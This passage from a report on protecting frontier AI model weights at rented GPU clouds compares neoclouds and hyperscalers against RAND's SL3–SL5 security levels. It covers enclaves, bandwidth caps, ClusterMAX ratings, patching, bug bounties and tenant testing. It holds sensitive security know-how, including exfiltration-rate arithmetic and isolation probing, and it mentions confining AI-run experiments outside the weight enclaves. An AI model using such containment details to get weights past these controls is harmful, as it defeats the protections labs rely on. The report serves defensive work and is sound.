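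Under the draft, a lab does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the machines that need direct access to the weights. These machines run only code that the lab has tested and signed, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclaves. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments. The buildings meet the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

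Each enclave has to fit in one building, and enclaves can't connect to each other over a network. If they need to exchange more data than the limit allows, someone has to carry it on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. A lab that rents halls from different neoclouds could then use them to train separate models, but couldn't easily split a single run across them.

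Stealing the methods behind a model is a separate problem, for which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* sets out five levels of its own. An employee can pass on a method in a short conversation, so limiting outgoing data does little to protect it. For the weights, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme. This fits the judgement in the 2024 report, which he co-wrote, that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

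The labs' safety policies also set security requirements. In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to document how its models would meet the required standard in a partner's environment. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended RAND levels for particular capabilities, up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set requirements without using RAND's levels. The companies revise these policies often, so the 2025 rules may no longer apply.

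From SL3 upwards, the RAND scale requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be as secure as the lab. A lab that claims SL3 while training at a neocloud is therefore also claiming that the neocloud meets SL3.

### Who can meet which demand

The table's SL3 and SL4 requirements come from RAND, and its SL5 requirements come mainly from Thiergart and colleagues. The row on the management network is an inference from their general rules about outside connections.

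| Control | Who has to meet it | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access by the lab's own people | Lab alone | Approved interfaces; at most 20 people can copy the weights | A day's wait before changes to the interface code | Signed code only; two people approve operations on weights |
| Vetting of the lab's staff | Lab alone | Background checks, repeated every six months for people with access | A programme like the one for American nuclear weapons staff | Verified interviews and intensive monitoring |
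| Security team | Lab alone | Two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is more | About 100 people | A continuing search for unknown flaws |
| Separation from other tenants | Operator | No shared machines; a cloud network reserved for sensitive data | A separate room | A network with no outside connections |
| Physical access | Operator | Two locked doors or checkpoints; guards not supplied by the building's owner | No one or two people can enter without further approval | A shielded building with double-door entrances |
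| Operator's staff | Operator | Security as good as the lab's; no third-party service can access the weights | No third party may enter the protected area | The highest vetting level, always in pairs; an escort for everyone else |
| Management network | Operator | As few connections as possible | Every connection defined, limited and monitored | No connection to the outside |
| Outbound bandwidth | Operator | Limits on some interfaces | A hardware cap on everything that leaves | A hardware cap around each enclave |
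| Firmware integrity | Operator at SL3, hardware maker above | Critical updates within seven days | Audited source code for all hardware | GPUs that reject unsigned firmware, even from an administrator |
| Weight encryption in use | Hardware maker | Not required | Confidential computing that also resists physical attack | GPUs that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between them and resist tampering |

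A lab's own practices can expose its weights even if the neocloud is secure. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, labs sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops, a practice that violates even SL2. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, which SL3 forbids. Giving ordinary engineers root on bare metal creates the same problem, because they can read the weights from memory or disk.

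RAND describes three ways to let researchers work on a model without letting them copy it. They can send data through a reviewed interface that returns only the model's results or the gradients needed for training. They can run any code on a server that releases, for example, no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Or they can work freely in an isolated room that no storage device may enter or leave. The lab can write the rules and software for all three, but on rented machines it needs the operator's help to enforce a limit in hardware.

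### How a bandwidth limit protects weights

A limit on outgoing data can stop a theft that nobody has noticed, because a frontier model's weights are much larger than most of what has to leave a training cluster. For SL4, RAND suggests capping total outgoing data at about 5% of the size of the weights per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or 1.6 kilobytes per second, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need 20 years to take the full weights.

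The real margin is smaller because a copy compressed to four bits per weight can still work well, and even part of the weights may be dangerous. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the size in memory. On that assumption, a thief could take a useful 100-gigabyte copy in two years, so a lab that wanted a 20-year margin would have to set the limit at 160 bytes per second.

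The boundary can surround a whole data centre, so the limit needn't slow traffic between GPUs. But it does restrict backups, so a lab that wants to keep a recent checkpoint with another provider, in case its neocloud goes bankrupt, would have to send it on encrypted drives. The operator's monitoring data would also count towards the limit.

A public service can't run under the same limit. At about four bytes per token, 1.6 kilobytes per second allows roughly 400 tokens per second, and one model in the tests by Yin and Wang produced seven times as many. So a lab that sells access to the finished model has to put another copy of the weights somewhere less isolated. Unless the service is equally secure by other means, the training hall's protections keep the weights safe only until that copy is made. RAND exempts models in public use from complete isolation at SL5 and calls for more research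 on protecting them.

### A dedicated bare-metal hall, leased for five years

Suppose a neocloud rents a new data hall from a landlord, fills it with Nvidia's Blackwell servers and leases everything to one lab for five years. The lab runs the operating systems and the scheduler, while the neocloud controls everything below them and does the repairs. Assume the lab meets all of its own demands.

No public assessment seems to place any neocloud or hyperscaler on RAND's scale, so the verdicts here and for the shared cluster are judgements.

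The hall meets the SL3 requirement for separation because no other customer uses the machines or the network. If the landlord supplies the guards, the first requirement it fails is the one for physical access. The neocloud can fix this by hiring a professional security company and adding a second locked door where one is missing. A hyperscaler would probably meet the physical access requirement in a building it owns, but it could have the same problem in one it leases.

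The operator's staff are also a risk, because whoever controls the BMCs can in principle reach the weights. CoreWeave's approval rule reduces that risk but doesn't make such access impossible. Amazon would offer better protection against its own staff if, as it claims, nobody can log in to its servers.

Neoclouds are also likely to fail SL3 on firmware. RAND requires critical updates, including firmware updates, to be installed on production systems within a week. The slow patching that Nanos and colleagues found at most neoclouds doesn't meet that deadline. A lab on bare metal can update its own operating system that quickly but has to wait for the operator to update the BMC. Hyperscalers can miss such deadlines too, as Azure's outdated GPU driver suggests.

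All these faults have known remedies, so a good neocloud could probably bring such a hall to SL3. The contract would also have to cover replacement servers and repairs, because an altered BMC or a discarded disk could defeat the other protections.

The hall would first fail SL4 because the rules bar third parties from the protected area, and the neocloud's technicians have to enter it to replace broken parts. A hyperscaler that rented a hall to a lab would fail for the same reason. Google would avoid this problem if it trained its own models in its own building with its own staff. The lab could train its employees to do the repairs, but it would then be doing part of the work it was paying the neocloud to do.

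RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the SL4 storage rules but that "a more boutique service" might, so it must accept some involvement by an outside operator. Even if an assessor allowed escorted technicians, weight encryption would still be a problem because, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, commercial threat models for confidential computing exclude physical attacks. This gap is in the GPU, so a contract with the neocloud can't close it, and a hyperscaler that buys the same GPU has it too. RAND requires confidential computing only "when available", so a lenient assessor might waive the requirement for now.

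For a network card or GPU to pass the SL4 firmware test, RAND wants someone to audit the firmware's source code, which only the maker can allow. The maker's signature on the firmware is not enough. In 2024, RAND called these two components a particularly large gap.

The hall fails SL5's physical access requirements because an ordinary data centre has no shielding to block the radio signals that computers give off. Thiergart and colleagues also want shielded racks around the machines that process the weights. A neocloud can include these in a new building, but they are hard to add once the servers are running. The chips are even harder to change, because their makers have to build in the security features before finalising the design. A hall leased in late 2026 would still be under contract in 2031, possibly with GPUs that lack the features SL5 requires. No hyperscaler is known to meet SL5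 either.

### A shared managed cluster

Now suppose the lab rents 64 servers through a managed Kubernetes service. It has those servers to itself but shares switches, storage and monitoring with other customers. The provider runs the control plane.

This cluster fails SL3 at the first control the operator has to meet, separation from other tenants, because its network isn't reserved for sensitive data. A hyperscaler's ordinary service fails this control too. RAND cites AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for American government work, as an example of an acceptable network and says standard AWS isn't one. A lab could meet this control by using GovCloud if it is eligible and can get enough GPUs there.

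The shared cluster would probably fail again because the operator's staff can reach the lab's machines through the control plane. If the provider puts two tenants on the same servers, as one provider did in the 2026 tests, the cluster also breaks SL3's ban on shared machines.

SL4 doesn't suit this kind of product. The lab can't put a hardware limit around its part of the cluster while its data constantly crosses to shared storage. The operator would have to give the lab its own storage, switches, monitoring and room, which would make the product much like the dedicated hall.

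A well-run shared cluster could probably still meet SL2, which is mostly ordinary good security practice. SL2 may be enough for small experiments or models that anyone can download. The cluster whose software was more than two years out of date would fail even SL2, which requires frequent updates.

### The case for neoclouds at SL3 and above

Many neocloud sites are new, which helps because much of SL4 and SL5 depends on the building. A lab that signs before construction can ask for a separate room, its own management network and cables that limit outgoing data. Older data centres full of other customers' equipment are harder to change. Fluidstack's sites for Anthropic show that neoclouds will build for one customer, although nobody has published the sites' security design.

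Having a single large tenant also simplifies the rules. The operator admits fewer people and has fewer legitimate connections to account for, so unusual traffic is easier to spot. A hyperscaler may be less willing to let a lab control who enters a building, because much of its efficiency comes from running the same system everywhere. This is an inference from the two business models, and a hyperscaler would presumably make exceptions for a contract worth tens of billions of dollars.

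Some neoclouds show signs of taking strong attackers seriously. Thiergart and colleagues thank Fluidstack's security chief, Jason Kichen, and security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic, but note that this doesn't mean the people named endorse the draft. Nor does it show that Fluidstack meets the draft's requirements. CoreWeave's clusters met all of SemiAnalysis's criteria, and the company plans to run its platform in data centres accredited for classified work. However, SemiAnalysis's tests used only publicly known flaws, and RAND expects states to have many that nobody else knows about.

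### The case against

Landlords and contractors are the main weakness of neoclouds at SL3. Each extra company brings guards, electricians and cleaners whom the lab hasn't vetted. Thiergart and colleagues want a lab's main suppliers to pass its security requirements on to their subcontractors, with checks on companies further up the chain. On a site like Lambda's Texas project, a lab would have to trace each requirement through several contracts. Hyperscalers use contractors too, but where they own the building and design the servers, the lab has fewer companies to check.

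Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents without government help. A neocloud hiring quickly for several new sites will find this harder than most companies will. It may also have owners and lenders with a say in its business, and RAND says labs should vet investors and others in positions of influence at SL4. If the same standard applies to suppliers, it could be difficult for a company that keeps raising billions of dollars from new sources.

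Experience with state attackers is harder to acquire than physical security. For SL3, RAND recommends that a lab's security team include at least one person with practical experience of state-level attacks, and for SL4, at least ten. Neoclouds disclose too little about their staff for outsiders to know whether they have this experience, though CoreWeave does assign people to insider and geopolitical threats. The hyperscalers have fought state hackers for much longer, but that experience didn't stop Storm-0558 from stealing a Microsoft signing key.

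Neoclouds have a short track record, so neither side has much evidence. There is no public case of a state stealing weights from a neocloud, but many experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

SL3 looks achievable in a dedicated hall at one of the stronger neoclouds, but a weaker one would probably fail on patching or staff access. Moving to a hyperscaler wouldn't solve the hardest problems of reaching SL4, because another company's staff would still be near the lab's weights and the GPUs would often be the same. A lab that expects a determined state to target a particular model therefore can't rely on either kind of provider with today's hardware.

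## What an outsider can check before renting

There is no public assessment of neoclouds against RAND's scale, so a lab has to judge a provider from weaker public signals. A signal is more useful if it is hard for a badly secured provider to fake and closely related to tenant isolation.

### Which signals deserve the most weight

| Rank | Signal | How hard it is to fake | How closely it tracks tenant isolation |
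|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside tests from a tenant's position | Hard, though a provider can prepare one cluster specially | Directly, for that cluster on that day |
| 2 | Patch speed after a known CVE | Hard, because tenants can read many version numbers | Closely for container escapes, hardly at all for network partitions |
| 3 | Published advisories and incident reports | Fairly hard, because they admit faults, but a provider can leave things out | Depends on the fault |
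| 4 | Architecture documents | Easy to write, but tenants can check some claims | Closely, if they are true and specific |
| 5 | A paid bug bounty | Fairly hard, because a provider with many flaws would have to pay often | Only if the rules cover isolation |
| 6 | Certificates | Fairly hard, because an outsider has to sign | Loosely |
| 7 | Membership of NVIDIA's early-warning programme | Easy to claim, because customers have no list to check | Loosely |
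| 8 | Marketing claims | Free | Hardly at all |

This order is a matter of judgement. Architecture documents rank above certificates, even though they are easier to produce, because customers can test a precise claim. For example, if a provider says every tenant has its own Kubernetes cluster, a customer who sees another tenant's namespaces knows that something is wrong.

### How ClusterMAX works

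The best-known outside test is SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX rating. Version 1.0 rated 26 providers in March 2025. Version 2.0, in November 2025, rated 84 and drew on interviews with more than 140 customers. For version 2.0, *GPU Cloud Reviews* lists one Platinum provider, five Gold, 12 Silver and 19 Bronze. SemiAnalysis doesn't recommend the rest, more than half of those rated, in some cases because they had not yet opened to customers or had nothing left to rent.

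| Provider | Version 1.0, March 2025 | Version 2.0, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum |
| Nebius | Gold | Gold |
| Crusoe | Gold | Gold |
| Microsoft Azure | Gold | Gold |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold |
| Together | Gold | Silver |
| Lambda | Silver | Silver |
| Amazon Web Services | Silver | Silver |
| Google Cloud | Bronze | Silver |

The grades for version 1.0 come from Blocks and Files. CoreWeave was the only Platinum provider in both versions, so it ranked above every hyperscaler.

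Version 3.0 came out on September 23, 2026, and CoreWeave received Platinum again. CoreWeave says it is the only provider to have reached the top grade three times in a row, but another provider may also have received Platinum in the latest round.

### Why a good grade is not a security grade

Version 2.0 has ten categories: security, lifecycle (how easily customers can start, expand and leave), orchestration, storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. The list that SemiAnalysis sent to providers has 57 main items, of which four come under security:

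- an outside audit or certificate, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001
- any further compliance needed to sell to customers around the world
- a backend network that keeps tenants apart
- current drivers and firmware, with a process for announcing and patching new flaws

Security therefore makes up 7% of the items, and the only security item directly about isolation is the one on the backend network. The list gives no weights, so security could count for more or less than 7% of the final grade.

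A provider can also gain from factors unrelated to security, such as investment from Nvidia or AMD, which counts in the partnerships category. Nvidia invested $2 billion in CoreWeave in January 2026 and announced the same amount for Nebius in March, according to Asianet Newsable. These investments may help both companies obtain GPUs, but they don't isolate tenants from one another.

Hyperscalers get lower grades for reasons a security team might not care about. In April 2026 Nanos and colleagues criticised them for slow default storage, network tuning that can take weeks or months, paid trials and extra charges for support. AWS's Silver grade therefore doesn't show that its isolation is weaker than CoreWeave's.

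SemiAnalysis also grades providers relative to their peers, so a Gold provider may only be better than weak competitors. A lab can learn more about security from a low grade, because lacking a basic certificate is enough to put a provider in the "not recommended" group.

Security probably counts for more in version 3.0. Nanos and colleagues describe a change from basic version checks in the first two rounds to full security audits in 2026. But CoreWeave's announcement of its latest grade is mostly about reliability and performance. In it, SemiAnalysis's founder, Dylan Patel, praises the company for detecting slow GPUs and checking servers before use, but not for isolating tenants.

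### SemiAnalysis's business with the companies it rates

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, rental price data and models of the AI industry. It has also worked for at least one company that it rates. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* says Nebius commissioned SemiAnalysis to compare the cost of three workloads across providers, and Nebius was cheapest for all three. AWS cost 9% more than Nebius with equal GPU prices, and up to 113% more with SemiAnalysis's own price data. The paid study also used a ClusterMAX grade to define one of the competitors, a composite of Silver-tier providers.

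CoreWeave advertises its grade. Its page *SemiAnalysis’s Platinum ClusterMAX™ Rating* features a conversation between Patel and CoreWeave's chief technology officer, but doesn't mention any payment.

In version 1.0 of ClusterMAX, Patel and colleagues stated that they had prepared the ratings independently and that none of SemiAnalysis's pay from clients was, or would be, related to the ratings. SemiAnalysis also states in a legal notice on the ClusterMAX website that the companies' logos imply no affiliation or sponsorship. That notice is about trademarks and doesn't rule out paid work.

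No public evidence suggests that Nebius paid for its ClusterMAX grade. It has been rated Gold since the first version of ClusterMAX, and SemiAnalysis has reason to keep the rating credible because its other clients use it. But outsiders can't inspect SemiAnalysis's client list, so a lab should treat ClusterMAX as a useful test by a company that sells to both GPU clouds and their customers.

### Patch speed and early warnings

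A customer can measure how quickly a provider installs patches, without relying on a rating, by comparing the date Nvidia publishes a fix with the date it appears on the provider's new machines. A freshly rented machine is the fairest sample because no customer has had a chance to postpone the update.

Providers differ in how quickly they patch. SemiAnalysis finished testing for version 2.0 on September 15, 2025, about two months after Nvidia fixed the NVIDIAScape flaw, and had found more than a dozen providers on which the escape still worked. A provider that patches once a month leaves a newly published flaw open for about 15 days on average and a month at most.

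Nvidia's early-warning programme is meant to close this gap. Members get advance notice of a flaw but have to keep it secret until Nvidia publishes it. SemiAnalysis says top-tier providers belong to the programme but doesn't name them. AMD set up its own programme after SemiAnalysis and several providers pressed for one.

Membership shows only that a provider could have patched early. A provider that still waits for its monthly maintenance date gains nothing from the warning. AI may also make the programme less useful. Nanos and colleagues quote Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, as saying that private lists are a waste of time for flaws found by AI, because other people with the same models will find them too. Nanos and colleagues still recommend that neoclouds join, which makes sense as long as some flaws remain hard to find.

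### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws that its own staff may have missed. Good rules state which systems researchers may test and include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules.

| Provider | What Nanos and colleagues reported in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud | Published rules and safe harbour; top rewards of six figures; live hacking events with prize pools above $100,000 |
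| Amazon Web Services and Oracle | Published rules and safe harbour; criticised as less generous |
| Together | A paid programme through HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for others |
| Every other neocloud known to SemiAnalysis | At best a contact address in a security.txt file, the standard place for one on a website |

The finding about Together dates from August 30, 2026, and could soon be outdated, because a neocloud can hire HackerOne or a similar company at any time. SemiAnalysis may also have missed bug bounty programmes open only to invited researchers. A customer can ask the provider for its current bounty rules and check whether they cover isolation between tenants, since a bounty limited to the company's website would reveal little about its clusters.

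Together's drop from Gold to Silver in 2025 is another reason not to read ClusterMAX as a security ranking. Together is the only neocloud known to pay for reports of security flaws, yet Nebius and Crusoe kept their Gold grades without a known bounty.

A bounty is also useful only if the company is willing to pay it. Nanos and colleagues report that AMD denied a researcher $10,000 for a serious flaw by changing its rules afterwards. It also made him keep quiet for 124 days instead of the usual 90.

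### What a trial tenant can test

A lab can learn more from a short trial than from most documents. It should first get written permission that names the machines, dates and test methods, because accessing a computer without authorisation can be a crime even if the computer was unsecured. The provider can allow tests of its own systems and of the lab's machines, but it generally can't consent on behalf of another customer.

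With that permission, a trial tenant can check several things:

- **Software versions.** SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a cluster with a daily list of minimum safe versions and takes a few minutes. One of its checks tries the NVIDIAScape escape with harmless code, so the permission should cover that too.
- **The owner of the network address.** A public register shows which company an internet address belongs to. When SemiAnalysis looked up the addresses of some smaller providers, it found Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS behind them. A lab renting from such a reseller has to check two companies.
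- **Visible neighbours.** On the InfiniBand fabric, a tenant with four standard servers should see about 32 endpoints, one for each GPU's network connection. In 2025 SemiAnalysis saw far more than its own endpoints at many providers. Strange names in Kubernetes or on a dashboard are a similar warning.
- **Management interfaces.** The tenant can test whether a BMC, a switch or the inside of a BlueField card answers at all. It doesn't need to log in, because a tenant shouldn't be able to reach them.

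The most convincing test is for the lab to try to see or reach one of its own accounts from another, so that any data it exposes is its own. If another customer's data appears anyway, the lab should stop and tell the provider, as the SemiAnalysis testers did when they saw 532 endpoints.

A provider that knows about a test can prepare for it. SemiAnalysis sent its criteria to providers on August 6, 2025, and believes many then delayed handing over their clusters for weeks. Some used the time to patch critical flaws they had just learned of. A lab can get a more representative sample by also renting a single machine through the provider's ordinary website and reading its version numbers, but this won't show how the provider sets up a large cluster.

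### What a trial tenant cannot see

A tenant can't see most staff access from inside a cluster. It may find a provider's key on its servers, but it can't see who holds a copy or who can log in through the baseboard management controller (BMC). It can ask the provider for a record of staff logins, but the record's reliability depends on the system that produces it.

A tenant can't see the firmware's history either. They can sometimes read a version number, but the altered firmware in the Cloudborne test had the same number as the original. Only the provider knows who used the server before and what was done to clean it.

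An outsider also can't easily judge whether the provider would notice an intruder. With the agreement of the provider's security chief, a lab could do something harmless but suspicious, such as making a burst of failed logins, without telling the staff on duty. If nobody calls the lab about it, that is an important warning sign. A call would show only that the staff noticed one obvious event, and a skilled spy would be harder to detect.

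The contract can cover some of what the lab can't check. Patel and colleagues advise customers to demand tenant isolation on both the Ethernet and InfiniBand networks, and to name the InfiniBand keys in the contract. The lab may still be unable to verify every key, but a provider that must sign such a list will at least have to ask its engineers whether the keys are set.

### CoreWeave, Nebius and Azure compared

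Azure is the most useful hyperscaler for this comparison because SemiAnalysis has published security results for it. The table leaves out marketing claims because all three companies praise their own security.

| Signal | CoreWeave | Nebius | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Platinum overall in 2026; did better than Azure in a published version comparison | Gold overall in 2025; not named in the August 2026 security findings | Passed some version checks and failed others |
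| Patch speed | Current Nvidia driver when tested; usual delay not public | Not public | Outdated Nvidia driver when tested; usual delay not public |
| Advisories and incident reports | Publishes advisories; reported no material incident up to March 2026 | Describes its security yearly; weaker duty to report incidents | Has publicly reported serious break-ins |
| Architecture documents | Separate Kubernetes clusters; isolation in network cards | Separation by virtual machine; some cluster software is open source | Detailed descriptions of its security chips and controllers |
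| Paid bug bounty | None known in August 2026 | None known in August 2026 | Yes, with six-figure top rewards |
| Certificates | SOC 2 Type II; ISO status needs checking | SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 | SOC 2 Type II, FedRAMP High |
| NVIDIA's early-warning programme | Not public | Not public | Not public |

CoreWeave has the best published results from outside tests, but its Platinum grade covers much more than security, and most of the evidence comes from one firm, SemiAnalysis. CoreWeave has no known bug bounty to encourage others to report flaws that SemiAnalysis missed. A lab could ask CoreWeave when it patched the last few serious Nvidia flaws.

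SemiAnalysis found an outdated driver in the Azure environments it tested, but Microsoft gives outsiders the strongest incentive to report flaws. Other Azure services may differ, so a lab considering Azure should run the version checks on the exact service it plans to rent.

The missing information about Nebius makes its isolation harder to judge, but isn't evidence that the isolation is weak. A customer can inspect the public code of Soperator, Nebius's software for running Slurm on Kubernetes, but not the settings that separate one tenant from another. A lab could also ask to see the security part of the evaluation Databricks did before choosing Nebius. If either company refuses, the lab can ask Nebius for two trial accounts and permission to try to get from one into the other.
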